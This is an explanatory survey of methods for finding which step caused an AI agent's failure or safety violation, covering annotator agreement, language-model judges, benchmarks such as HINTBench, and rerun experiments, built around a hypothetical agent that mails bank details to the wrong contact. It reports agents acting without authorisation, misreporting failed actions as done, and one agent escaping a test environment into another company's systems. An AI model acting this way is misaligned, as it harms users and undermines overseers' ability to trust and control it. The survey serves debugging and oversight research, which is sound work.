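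The researchers ranked the steps in each run by how many annotators had blamed them, rather than choosing a single step. They then asked each of six language models three times to find the mistakes, and ranked the steps by how often the model blamed them. They compared the rankings using nDCG, a score with a maximum of 1 that gives most credit for putting the most widely blamed steps near the top. For the top five steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long runs and 0.79 on the short ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. All six models beat the random rankings on both sets.

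The paper concludes that language models had looked nearly useless on Who&When because the test required a single answer. That may be part of the explanation, but the comparison also involves newer models and different runs. Scoring the same answers both ways would isolate the effect of the ranking. A score of 0.44 on the longer runs still leaves much room for improvement.

### Why the safety datasets show more agreement

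Felicia and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for the divergence point, their version of the first unsafe step. Sun and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for whether a phone agent's run was safe. Their two annotators differed by an average of 0.41 steps on where the first unsafe action occurred.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) labels whole runs rather than steps. For each unsafe run, annotators choose one category for the source of the risk, one for the way the agent failed, and one for the resulting harm. Three graduate students independently labelled 50 unsafe runs. On average, their labels matched the dataset's final labels 84.7% of the time for the source, 67.3% for the type of failure and 84.7% for the harm.

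The studies differ in several ways that affect agreement, so these numbers don't show that unsafe steps are easier to locate than ordinary errors.

The safety runs are fairly short, averaging 12.7 steps in Felicia and colleagues' data and mostly lasting 5 to 12 in Sun and colleagues'. Longer runs seem harder to label. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators find the earliest mistake responsible for each of 486 task failures. Agreement (kappa) was 0.91 on customer-service and similar tool-use runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120. The two sets of runs also differed in subject, so length may not explain the whole difference.

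Felicia and colleagues had language models write runs in which the agent goes rogue at a chosen step, so the annotators were looking for a deliberate break. The researchers also regenerated runs that failed review. Sun and colleagues used runs by working agents, but their annotators first discarded runs that were incomplete, contained personal information, or showed unsafe behavior they could not clearly define. Only about 18% of the runs remained. Both procedures make the test data cleaner, but they remove the kind of ambiguity that investigators of real accidents have to deal with.

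People find it easier to agree that something went wrong than to agree on why. When five reviewers checked all 1,000 runs in ATBench, they changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on 5, but they revised at least one explanatory label on 129 of the 497 unsafe runs. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Hu, Shukla and Huang) reports high agreement, with a kappa of 0.929, on whether the agent or a defect in the task was to blame for coding failures. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators marked the root-cause step of failed computer-use runs, but the published kappas of 0.77 to 0.88 measure agreement on whether the agent completed its task, not on which step was the root cause.

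Even when annotators are asked about steps, their agreement depends on how the question is worded. Qi and colleagues' annotators agreed much more on 29-step runs than the MP-Bench figures would suggest for runs of about that length. They had to name one mistake, and could ignore any that the agent later repaired. In a separate sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues counted 381 local errors, or about 7.6 per run. The agents later repaired 62% of these errors, excluding the one critical error in each run. Annotators who are asked for every mistake therefore have to make many more borderline judgements than those asked only for the one that mattered.

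The MP-Bench percentages leave out the steps that nobody blamed. Suppose two annotators each blame two steps in a 33-step run, with one in common. They agree about 31 of the 33 steps, or 94%, but about only one of the three steps that either blamed. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, while an average distance counts near misses as smaller disagreements. An average of 0.41 steps could mean that annotators usually chose the same step and were occasionally far apart, or that they were often one step apart. In the supplier report, one step separates addressing the draft from sending it, and a monitor may need to treat those actions differently.

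| Source | Kind of failure | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* | Task | Every mistaken step | All three blamed 16.2% of the steps that anyone blamed |
| Qi and colleagues | Task | Earliest mistake responsible for the failure | Kappa 0.91 on shorter runs, 0.67 on longer ones |
| Felicia and colleagues | Safety | Step where the agent turns rogue | Kappa 0.82 |
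| Sun and colleagues | Safety | Whether the run was unsafe, and the first unsafe step | Kappa 0.78, and 0.41 steps apart on average |
| Li and colleagues | Safety | Source, failure type and harm for the whole run | 84.7%, 67.3% and 84.7% matched the final labels |

For their safety figures, Sun and colleagues measured agreement on a fifth of their 204 runs, or about 41, half of which would be unsafe if the sample matched the dataset. Felicia and colleagues write in their main text that people reviewed every run, but in their appendix that people reviewed only the runs where a second model had disagreed with the planned label, plus a fifth of the others.

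None of these safety figures measures agreement about enabling steps, such as the attachment in the supplier report. Annotators might agree that the agent first broke the rule when it sent the email but disagree about whether it should have included the bank details.

### What a disagreement means

Someone using the labels needs to know why the annotators disagreed, because an annotator's oversight should be handled differently than an ambiguous guideline or an accident with several causes. The annotators' written reasons are the best place to look.

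Some disagreements come from annotators' mistakes. For example, an annotator might blame step 2 of the supplier report because they think the lookup returned only the outsider, then withdraw the label when a colleague points out that the result listed both people. The team should correct such mistakes, and a majority vote will remove most of them if annotators work independently and rarely make the same one.

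A vote is less helpful when the guideline is unclear. If the guideline asks for the "first unsafe step" without defining "unsafe", one annotator may choose step 4 and another step 5. The team should define the term and relabel the affected runs, since a vote would only select the more popular interpretation.

Categories with similar meanings can cause the same trouble, and Li and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on failure types to them. Their list includes both acting without sufficient confirmation and improper tool use, which covers giving a tool the wrong parameters. Writing to the wrong J. Marsh fits both. A team could merge such categories or add a rule for choosing between them.

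Other disagreements remain after annotators agree on the facts and definitions. If the guideline asks which step caused the leak, one annotator can name step 3 and another step 4, and both will be right. The team should keep both answers in such cases, because a majority vote among three annotators would discard every step that only one of them blamed. In MP-Bench, that would be more than half of the blamed steps.

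The MP-Bench ranking keeps these steps but puts them at the bottom, and the paper recommends that developers fix the most widely blamed steps first. That is sensible for obvious mistakes but could work badly for enabling steps, which look harmless on their own and so may attract fewer votes. If all three annotators blamed the wrong address and only one blamed the attachment, the attachment would rank lower even though the leak required both. Vote counts partly reflect how easy a problem is to see, so developers deciding what to fix also need evidence of how much each step contributed to the harm.

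## Having a language model read the record

The Who&When experts needed about 27 minutes per run, so a developer with thousands of failed runs will want a language model to read the records. The model, called a judge, receives the user's request, the record and a definition of the label, and returns a step number with a reason. Some tests also give it the correct answer to the task. Nobody reruns the agent, so the judge works from the same evidence as a human reader. Most tests of these judges use task failures. The main exception is HINTBench, which uses episodes in which agents break safety constraints.

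### Three ways to present the record

With GPT-4o as the judge, Zhang and colleagues compared three procedures on Who&When:

- All at once: the judge reads the complete record and names a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads one more step at a time, decides whether it contains a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds.
- Repeated halving: the judge decides which half of the record contains the mistake, then reads only that half, and continues until one step is left.

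The supplier report shows how each method can fail. Reading step by step, the judge has to decide about the attachment at step 3 before it has seen the wrong address. If it objects to the bank details, it stops and never reaches step 4. Halving splits the episode into steps 1–3 and steps 4–6, but the leak needed the attachment from the first half and the address from the second. Whichever half the judge picks, it permanently discards one of these causes. A 64-step record requires six choices in a row, and if each is right 80% of the time, all six are right only 26% of the time. A judge that reads everything at once avoids these problems, but it has to pick one detail out of a long text.

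Who&When has 126 runs of at most 10 steps by automatically assembled teams of agents, and 58 runs of up to 130 steps by a hand-built team. The table gives the percentage of labelled steps that the judge found in each part when it had the correct answer to the task. It also gives the average over both parts with and without that answer.

| Procedure | Short runs | Long runs | Average of all four conditions | Tokens per long run |
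|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 | 11.6 | – |
| All at once | 12.5 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 25.5 | 7.0 | 14.2 | 87,720 |
| Repeated halving | 24.0 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 34,659 |

The best average was 14.2%, less than three percentage points better than guessing. It became the standard starting point for later work. On the longest runs, from 93 to 130 steps, all three procedures found almost nothing.

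On the long runs, reading everything at once came within five steps of the labelled step 43.1% of the time, against 33.6% for reading step by step. It was also the best method for naming the responsible agent. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried using it to pick the agent, then going step by step through only that agent's actions. This combination found 12.3% of the labelled steps in the long runs and used 149,177 tokens per run.

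### Better judges and fuller records

Newer models do much better with no special procedure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several models directly. GPT-5.6 Terra found 52.4% of the labelled steps in the short runs, and Opus 4.8 found 39.3% in the long ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 runs. If so, a single run would change the second figure by 3.6 points, but the improvement since GPT-4o is many times larger.

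Even a stronger judge cannot recover what the record omits. Who&When stores what each agent wrote, but not the prompt and history it was responding to. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, concluded that in at least 21% of its runs, developers could not reliably identify the step at fault from such a record. In the supplier report, a record like this might show that the agent addressed the draft to the outsider, but not what the lookup returned. The agent made a mistake at step 4 if it saw two people called J. Marsh, but the contact tool was to blame if the agent saw only the outsider.

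Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a set of 220 task failures from three agent systems, with every agent's full input and the system's configuration. A judge that could search these records with tools found 30% of the labelled steps. Without the inputs and configuration, it found 17%. Most of the drop came from losing the inputs, since removing them alone lowered the score to 19%.

TraceElephant's scores are not directly comparable with Who&When's, because TraceElephant labels the step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, the label goes to the second agent. Reading everything at once found 28.1% of the steps and going step by step found 16.7%, the reverse of the order on Who&When. This reversal is a reason for developers to test a procedure on their own records before choosing it.

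### Guiding the judge's search

Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, tried to separate the step that introduced an error from later steps that merely inherited it. Their method has four stages:

1. A model writes down how the task ought to go, using the request, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer, but not the steps themselves. It then summarises the record in short stretches and lists suspicious steps.
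2. The model labels the links between suspicious steps. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, have nothing to do with it, or introduce a new error. Errors that the agent corrected or never used drop out.
3. The model keeps up to three candidates and considers whether correcting each one would have produced the right answer. It picks the earliest that passes.
4. The model compares its pick with the steps up to two places away, arguing for and against each, and switches if a neighbor has the stronger case.

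The first stage ignores the steps because an early error can make everything after it look reasonable. A judge that checks only whether the record is internally consistent may miss the error.

In the supplier report, the method would move the blame for sending the email from step 5 to step 4, because step 5 only used the address chosen in step 4. Step 3, which built the attachment, did not affect the choice of address, so it would stay on the list only if it departed from the expected way of doing the job. The choice between steps 3 and 4 therefore depends on the model's judgement of what the report should contain, as it does with human labellers.

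Rafi and colleagues' method, FALAT, found 46.0% of the labelled steps in Who&When's short runs with MiniMax 2.5 and 29.1% in the long runs with DeepSeek V3.2. An earlier method that builds a causal graph from the log found 37.3% and 10.3% with the same models. Removing the summaries reduced accuracy most, by 10.3 points on the short runs in a test with GPT-5.4-Mini. But prompting the newest models directly now scores higher than both of FALAT's best results, so it is unclear how much the extra structure would help a strong judge. The third stage's result is also only a prediction, because nobody makes the correction and reruns the agent.

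Another approach is to give the judge explicit rules. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, which first converts the log to a common format. It then generates constraints from the tools' specifications and the organisation's policies, such as a ban on deleting data without the user's confirmation. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies. A checker lists every violation in the record with its evidence, and a language model uses this list to identify the first error from which the run could not recover. On 115 labelled failures, AgentRx located that step 23.6 percentage points more often than prompting alone.

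In the supplier report, a useful constraint would require the agent to confirm the recipient whenever a lookup returns more than one person. The checker would flag step 4 and cite the lookup result, which a reviewer could verify in seconds. It would not flag step 3 unless a policy covered attachments, and neither would a human labeller relying on written rules.

On very long records, a judge may blame the first plausible step it finds and leave the rest unread. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, give the example of an agent that broke out of an OpenAI test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators went through more than 70,000 messages and files, and repeated readings turned up evidence missed earlier.

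Raj and colleagues imitated this by prompting the judge three more times after its first answer, telling it to challenge that answer and look for unexamined evidence. In a control condition, they only asked it to reconsider. They tested both on 50 task failures with a median length of 286,000 tokens, where the judge had to classify the first consequential error. Opus 4.8's F1 score, which balances missed errors against false ones and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.471 to 0.608 with the extra searching and to 0.479 in the control condition. GPT-5.5 scored 0.569 in both conditions.

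The gains were smaller in absolute terms when the judge had to say where the error was. On 33 records of research agents, Opus 4.8 went from three correct answers (9.1%) to five (15.2%). On the short runs of Who&When, repeated prompting lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437. The judge had usually read everything the first time, so the prompts mostly led it to abandon correct answers.

More searching worked better than taking a vote. On another set of long records, a single reading by Opus 4.8 scored 0.482, while a majority vote over four separate readings scored 0.430. Four rounds of searching scored 0.543 and cost about half as much as the vote.

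### Small models trained to spot the step

A large model is an expensive reader, so some researchers train a small one for the job. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, convert the text of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network then scores each step in the context of the others. The final score for step t is

ℓₜ + βΔₜ + γbₜ, where bₜ = −(t − 1)/(T − 1).

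Here ℓₜ is the network's own score, Δₜ measures how abruptly the run changes at step t, β and γ are weights, and T is the number of steps. The last term is a penalty that grows towards the end of the run. Zhu and colleagues added it because the root causes of task failures tend to come early, while networks like theirs tend to attribute them to later steps.

StepFinder is a network trained on about 4,200 failures that a language model wrote. It found 29.6% of the labelled steps in Who&When's short runs and 23.0% in the long ones, while the best GPT-4o procedures in the same comparison found 20.1% and 7.5%. StepFinder took 0.61 seconds per short run, and the fastest GPT-4o procedure took 2.92 seconds.

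Removing the penalty on later steps lowered scores by nearly three points on each part. But the penalty may be a poor choice for safety work, because the actions that do damage, such as sending, deleting or paying, often come after much preparation. In the supplier report, bₜ is 0 for the folder listing and −0.8 for sending the email, the first unsafe step.

In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined why such training is needed. They compared faulty steps with other steps, using embeddings and the internal states of a language model as it read the record. By both measures, the faulty step looked much like the step before it and the rest of the run. They therefore selected the model layers that best separated the two kinds of step, added a measure of how far each step departs from the average step in successful runs, and trained an encoder to represent faulty steps as further from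 the others. This beat the strongest competing method by 5.65 points on the short runs of Who&When and 9.19 on the long ones.

Zheng and colleagues argue that judges already hold much of this information without using it. When they prompted the small model Qwen 7B on the short runs, it found at most 14.3% of the labelled steps, while a linear classifier that read the model's internal states found 47.6%. Unlike the prompted model, the classifier had learned from labelled examples, so some of the gap may come from patterns in the labels, such as where in a run the annotators usually found the mistake.

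### Task failures with a median of 145 steps

Most runs in Who&When are much shorter than the work agents now do. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 task failures that arose naturally in coding, travel planning, web browsing and similar work. The median run has 145 steps. Each label marks the earliest decisive error that the agents never repaired. In half of the runs, at least 48 steps followed that error.

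The researchers ran six methods on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The five existing methods found between 30.4% and 36.4% of the labelled steps on Who&When. On the long runs, the best of these five, which combines the votes of several simulated analysts, found 13.2%. Reading everything at once found 7.6%, going step by step 5.3%, halving 3.4% and FALAT 2.8%.

The sixth method, the researchers' own, found 24.1% and came within five steps of the label in 37.4% of runs. It summarises the record in segments, uses the summaries to pick candidate steps, and then goes back to the original text of those steps. If one agent was following another's instructions, the judge also sees those instructions and decides whether the error was already in them. Removing any one of the method's components lowered accuracy, but never by a statistically significant amount, so it is unclear which matters most.

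Stronger models helped less than they had on Who&When. On a 200-run subset, GPT-5.6 Sol found 17.0% of the steps when it read everything at once and 30.0% with the new method. The best result was 31.5%, with Kimi K3.

Human annotators also often disagreed. When two people labelled the same run independently, they chose exactly the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts later settled these disagreements, so a judge could score higher than 40.3%. Still, a score of around 30% is less poor compared with the human agreement rate, and some of the steps counted as the judge's errors are probably ones that a competent annotator would also have chosen.

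### Safety violations without an attacker

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct safety evidence. It contains 596 episodes, averaging 24 steps, in which the user means well, the tools work as described and nobody attacks the agent. In 430 of them, the agent still does something dangerous. In one example, which closely resembles the supplier report, an agent rescheduling a meeting skips the check on the recipient and sends private notes to the wrong contact. *HINTBench* leaves out ordinary bugs with no serious consequences.

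Language models wrote 536 of the episodes, starting from 30 hand-made settings such as banking and travel booking. To make an unsafe episode, a model took a safe one, planted between one and three violations at known steps, and rewrote what followed. The other 60 are reconstructions of patterns from safety audits of office agents. Each violation belongs to one of five categories, which divide into twelve types:

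- Goal: the agent does something the user did not authorise.
- Capability: it relies on a tool or permission it does not have.
- Factual: it states something that the evidence does not support.
- Procedural: it skips a required check or confirmation.
- State: it loses track of what it has done, for example by reporting a failed email as sent.

Three annotators voted to accept or reject each of 1,147 candidate episodes. Their kappa was 0.54, which is only moderate agreement, and it measures agreement on whole episodes rather than on the position of the violation. Wang and colleagues kept only the episodes that all three accepted, so the doubtful cases are missing, as in the other safety datasets.

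The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 with three people on the 536 model-written episodes. The people had trained with the annotators but had not seen the labels. All scores are F1, out of 100.

| Question | People | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the episode unsafe? | 91.04 | 80.34 | 10.70 |
| Which steps are at fault? | 89.63 | 58.18 | 31.45 |
| Which steps, and which of the five categories? | 81.62 | 45.88 | 35.74 |
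| Which steps, and which of the twelve types? | 73.20 | 36.07 | 37.13 |

Sonnet's scores of 80.34 and 36.07 measure different things. The first averages the results for safe and unsafe episodes, so a judge that called everything unsafe would still score about 43. The second requires both a step and a type. The comparison with people is more informative. People located violations almost as well as they detected unsafe episodes, but Sonnet fell much further behind them when it had to locate the steps. When the exact type was also required, Sonnet's score fell another 22 points and people's fell 16.

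The scoring was also lenient about location, counting any answer within three steps of the violation as correct. In the six-step supplier report, a judge could name any step and be marked correct for a violation at step 4. Scores for naming the exact step would presumably be lower.

No other model did much better. The highest score for step and type together was 37.93, from Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning, and turning that on did not help. All the models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher, as they have on Who&When.

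Wang and colleagues also cut off each unsafe episode just after its first violation and mixed these fragments with 400 harmless ones. GPT-5.5 had the best F1 score and classified 66% of the fragments correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built to guard agents mostly did little better than chance. Part of a judge's apparent skill on complete records may therefore come from seeing what happened later.

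HINTBench labels violations, so it does not measure whether judges can find enabling steps. In the supplier report, HINTBench's procedural category would cover the unchecked address at step 4. The attachment at step 3 would get a label only if the user had not authorised the bank details.

### Mistaking what came before the harm for its cause

A record shows only one run, so a judge can see which steps came before the harm but not what would have happened without them. Suppose the supplier-report agent had also misspelled the audit firm's name in the attachment's file name, just before the wrong address. Because the misspelling is easy to see and both errors involve the audit firm, a judge could give a convincing explanation of how the first led to the second. If correcting the spelling and rerunning the agent left the chance of a leak unchanged, that explanation would be wrong, but the original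 record would not show this.

The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. The record doesn't show that step 3 doubled the chance of a leak. Working that out requires knowing how often the agent picks the wrong address, which can't be determined from a single run in which it did.

Judges also tend to miss errors whose effects take time to appear. In the TraceElephant runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents led by a planner, the judge found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of the run but 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan is hard to tell from a good one until something goes wrong, and by then there are more obvious failures to blame. Enabling steps should be at least as hard to find, since they look harmless by definition.

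Training a scorer on labelled steps does not remove the difficulty, because the scorer learns what usually accompanies a label. If agents often make a failed tool call shortly before the real mistake, the scorer may learn to mark failed calls as the mistake. Reading the agent's reasoning may not identify the mistake either. Raj and colleagues point out that many commercial models do not reveal their reasoning, so the mistake may have occurred in a hidden part of the run.

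Some connections are visible in the record, however. For example, if the address in the draft exactly matches the second entry in the lookup result, a reader can be fairly confident where it came from. But the match does not show that the agent would have chosen correctly if the lookup had returned the entries in a different order.

### When a reading is good enough

Reading the record can be enough to label a step when the label concerns a broken rule. For example, a language model can use the rule, the lookup result and the steps that followed to judge whether the agent confirmed an ambiguous recipient. A complete record contains all of this evidence. The model should cite it so that a person can check the label without reading the whole run.

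Having a language model read the record can also be enough when a person will make the final decision. StepFinder put the labelled step among its top three candidates in 60% of Who&When's short runs, which would save a reviewer a good deal of reading. It did so in only 30% of the long runs, so a reviewer who checked only those three candidates would usually miss the step.

Counts over many runs can be useful even when individual labels are unreliable. All three of the original GPT-4o procedures correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often in the hand-built system, although they rarely found the exact step. But counting over many runs helps only if the judge's mistakes tend to cancel out. A judge that regularly overlooks early planning errors will undercount them however many runs it reads, and the developer may end up repairing the wrong component.

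A language model's reading of the record is not enough to establish that a particular step caused the harm. Before a company penalises that step in training, or names it as the cause in an incident report, it should test the model's answer by changing the step and running the agent again.

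## Rerunning the episode from an earlier step

A rerun restores an episode at an intermediate step, changes something there, and lets the agent continue. Repeating this many times shows how often the harm recurs. Shah describes an explicit version of the method in Causal Agent Replay, software for finding the step that caused an agent's failure.

### Five ways to change a run

Shah treats a run as a chain of causes. At step k the agent is in a state sₖ, which contains its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and every message so far. The model randomly samples an action aₖ based on that state, the tool returns a result oₖ, and both become part of the next state. At the end, a function scores the outcome y, which for the supplier report is 1 if the bank details leaked and 0 if not. Changing a step affects only what comes after it, so the investigator can leave the earlier steps unchanged.

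The software offers five kinds of change, shown here on the supplier report:

- Redraw the action: the agent chooses an address again at step 4, with no new instructions.
- Force another action: the agent has to ask the employee which J. Marsh to write to.
- Alter a tool result: the lookup at step 2 returns only the auditor.
- Edit the history: before step 4, the investigator inserts a rule about confirming recipients.
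- Swap the model: a different model takes over from step 3.

The agent's choices are partly random, so a single continuation is weak evidence of whether a step mattered. If the agent redraws its action at step 4, it leaks the details 40% of the time, so any one continuation could end either way. Shah therefore runs many continuations for each change and reports the share that end in harm, with a confidence interval.

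### Finding the point of commitment

Resampling a step means letting the same agent decide again at that step, with the earlier steps held fixed. The step's effect is the recorded outcome (1, because the episode ended in a leak) minus the harm rate in the reruns.

| Resampled step | What the agent decides again | Harm rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Everything after the folder listing | 0.20 | 0.80 |
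| 3 | The attachment, the address and what follows | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 | The address and what follows | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Whether to send | 1.00 | 0 |
| 6 | What to tell the employee | 1.00 | 0 |

Listing the folder had no influence on the leak, but an investigator who looked for the largest effect would blame steps 1, 2 and 3 equally. Resampling the listing helps only because the agent then remakes all its later decisions, and 80% of the time those decisions don't produce a leak. Any harmless step early in the run would show the same effect.

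Shah solves this by choosing the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which is the point of commitment. In the supplier report, this is step 4, because the agent always sends the draft once it has addressed it to the outsider.

Comparing neighbouring rows of the table shows how much each step added to the risk. Resampling step 4 keeps the recorded attachment and resampling step 3 does not, so including the bank details added 0.20, raising the risk from 0.20 to 0.40. Choosing the wrong address added 0.60, and the other steps added nothing. These amounts depend on the order of events. If the agent had picked the address first and built the attachment afterwards, the address would have added 0.30 and the attachment 0.50. Causal Agent Replay also includes a Shapley estimator, which averages each step's contribution over such orders.

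The point of commitment is a single late step, so on its own it leaves out enabling steps such as the attachment. It can also change with the number of reruns. Suppose the agent reconsidered at step 5 and withheld the email 2% of the time. In 20 reruns it would probably send the email every time, and the label would go to step 4. In 400 reruns it would withhold the email about eight times, enough for a standard interval to exclude zero, and the label would move to step 5. It is safer to set a minimum effect in advance and to publish the harm rate for every step alongside the chosen step.

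Shah tested the rule on a synthetic three-step model in which the middle step determined the outcome, and the rule identified that step. Shah reports no comparable test on a real agent.

### Forcing a different action

Resampling step 5 doesn't prevent the harm because the agent always sends the email. Forcing the agent to ask the employee before sending it does prevent the harm, provided the employee answers correctly and the agent follows the answer.

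These results are compatible because the two methods measure different things. Resampling shows whether the unmodified agent might have acted otherwise, while forcing an action shows whether a particular alternative would have prevented the harm. A developer who wants to know which of the agent's decisions went wrong should resample. A developer who is considering a confirmation prompt on outgoing mail should force the agent to ask before sending and check whether the harm still occurs.

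Forced actions run into the same trouble with later decisions. Suppose an investigator replaces the folder listing at step 1 with a file search that finds the same documents. Only 20% of the reruns leak, so the search seems to have prevented most of the harm. Canale and Soulis guard against this by comparing each replacement with a paired placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action from the same step. For the supplier report, the comparison looks like this:

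| Forced action | Harm rate | Harm rate with the placebo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: search for the files instead | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Step 3: leave out the bank details | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Step 4: use the auditor's address | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Step 5: ask before sending | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Comparison with the placebo rules out step 1 as a cause and attributes part of the outcome to step 3. It doesn't separate step 4, where the agent made a mistake, from step 5, where someone could still have stopped it, so the definition of the label has to make that distinction.

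As a placebo, Canale and Soulis restored each failed task run at a random step and repeated the original action, and the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. They had already discarded runs that often recovered when restarted at the first irreversible action, and the remaining runs recovered from that point only 3.5% of the time on average. The chance of a lucky recovery therefore depends on the starting step, so the placebo has to start from the same step as the repair.

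The choice between adjacent steps can greatly affect the result. In one run, an agent handled a complaint about late deliveries in 44 steps and failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models that diagnosed the run replaced the email at step 43. Seven of those replacements succeeded in all five continuations and the other two succeeded in four, while the placebo succeeded in one. Another model changed a refund amount at step 42. That replacement never succeeded, although repeating the original refund succeeded in three of five continuations.

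With only five continuations, though, the estimated success rate is imprecise. If three of the five succeed, the 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.88. Canale and Soulis's averages over 62 failed runs are much more dependable than their result for any one run, which is a problem for an investigator with only one accident to explain.

### How many reruns are enough

Shah uses the Wilson interval, which behaves sensibly with small samples. If a share p of K reruns ends in harm, the 95% interval is

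(p + z²/2K ± z√(p(1 − p)/K + z²/4K²)) / (1 + z²/K), with z = 1.96.

Suppose an investigator resamples step 4 of the supplier report 20 times and eight reruns leak. Then p = 0.4 and the interval is about 0.22 to 0.61, which is narrow enough to show that the agent was not yet committed at step 4 but too wide to show that the attachment mattered. Four leaks in 20 reruns from step 3 would give an overlapping interval of about 0.08 to 0.42. The investigator would need about 80 reruns from each step to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 0.2 and 0.4.

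An investigator needs far more reruns when the harm is rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 would normally leak, and an enabling step raised the chance to two in 1,000. At the lower rate, the investigator would need about 3,000 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. Detecting the increase with 80% probability would take about 23,500 reruns from before the step and as many from after it.

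The point of commitment takes far fewer reruns to find, even for a rare harm. If none of 20 reruns from an early step leaks, the interval for the probability of a leak is 0 to 0.16, far below the probability of 1 after the agent has committed itself. A small number of reruns can therefore locate where a rare accident became inevitable but miss the earlier steps that enabled it.

Rerunning a 64-step episode 20 times from every step takes 1,280 reruns. An investigator who needs only the point of commitment, the step at which harm becomes certain, can use binary search, because once harm is certain it remains certain at every later step. That takes six rounds, or 120 reruns. If harm is very likely but not yet certain at a step, all 20 reruns may still end in harm, and the search will then return too early a step.

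### Correcting a step to see whether the run recovers

Several methods replace a suspect action with a better one and check whether the agent then succeeds. This test is close to the definition of a decisive error. All the results below come from task failures.

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the failed run and the correct answer to the task. The model proposed a correction to the first step, and the agents redid everything after it. If the run still failed, the model tried the second step, and so on until a correction led to success. The step where that happened was labeled as the one to blame.

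With one rerun per step, chance can determine which step gets the label. In the supplier report, 80% of reruns from step 1 avoid the leak regardless of how the model changes the folder listing. If its changes to steps 1 and 2 don't affect the outcome, the label goes to step 1 in 80% of cases, to step 2 in 16% (0.2 × 0.8), and to step 3 in the remaining 4%. It never goes to step 4, where the agent picked the wrong address. The error would be smaller for an agent that nearly always fails, because fewer of its reruns would succeed by chance.

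AgenTracer also plants faults in successful runs and labels the planted step as the error if the rerun fails. This has the opposite weakness, since the rerun might have failed without the fault. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated 54 successful web-agent runs three times each without planting faults, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once.

How often failed runs recover by themselves depends heavily on the task. Luan and colleagues restarted 536 failed runs on difficult web tasks from the beginning, up to three times each, and only 6.90% ever succeeded. *MASIF* (2026) compared continuing a failed run unchanged with continuing it after a local correction. On GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems, 42.1% of the failed runs recovered unchanged, and the correction added no clear benefit. In four of the seven configurations tested, however, the correction substantially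 raised the recovery rate.

This is a reason for caution about the best result in *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which also came from GSMPlus. Before designing their method, the researchers reviewed 29 runs from Who&When and judged 14 of the labels uncertain, often because the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own error. DoVer therefore splits a run into attempts and asks a language model which step made each one fail. It then edits the lead agent's plan, or its instruction to another agent, and resumes from a saved checkpoint. The edited attempts succeeded 17.6% of the time on the Who&When tasks, 27.5% on an easier set of research questions, and 49% on GSMPlus. The paper reports no reruns without an edit, and chance may account for much of the 49%. Subtracting the 42.1% in *MASIF* would not show how much, because the two papers used different GSMPlus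 runs.

Ma and colleagues do check whether the agents carried out the edit, which matters because a failed repair can have several explanations. They run each edit three times and sort the results as follows:

- Validated: at least two runs succeed.
- Partially validated: fewer than two succeed, but at least two follow the edit and make clear progress.
- Refuted: fewer than two succeed, and at least two follow the edit without clear progress.
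- Inconclusive: anything else.

In one run, the suspected error was that a browsing agent had failed to open a file. The agent had already opened it, so telling it to do so changed nothing, and the hypothesis was counted as refuted. In another run, the edit told the agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent had no tool for scrolling that far, so the result was inconclusive. After the researchers improved the browsing agent's tools, edits of this kind solved the task. Between 29% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive, depending on the dataset. An investigator who treated every failed repair as evidence that the step was not at fault would often be wrong.

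However, the validation threshold does little to exclude lucky successes. A useless edit to step 1 of the supplier report would avoid the leak in at least two of three reruns 90% of the time. *VERSE* (2026) accepts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds, but the same useless edit would still pass both replays 64% of the time. Repetition filters out lucky successes only when the agent rarely recovers without help, so neither rule can replace a placebo.

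*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses an even more lenient test. A language model generates three replacements for each step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. If the later steps are random, each step has three chances to count as responsible by luck, and the folder listing in the supplier report would count as responsible 99% of the time.

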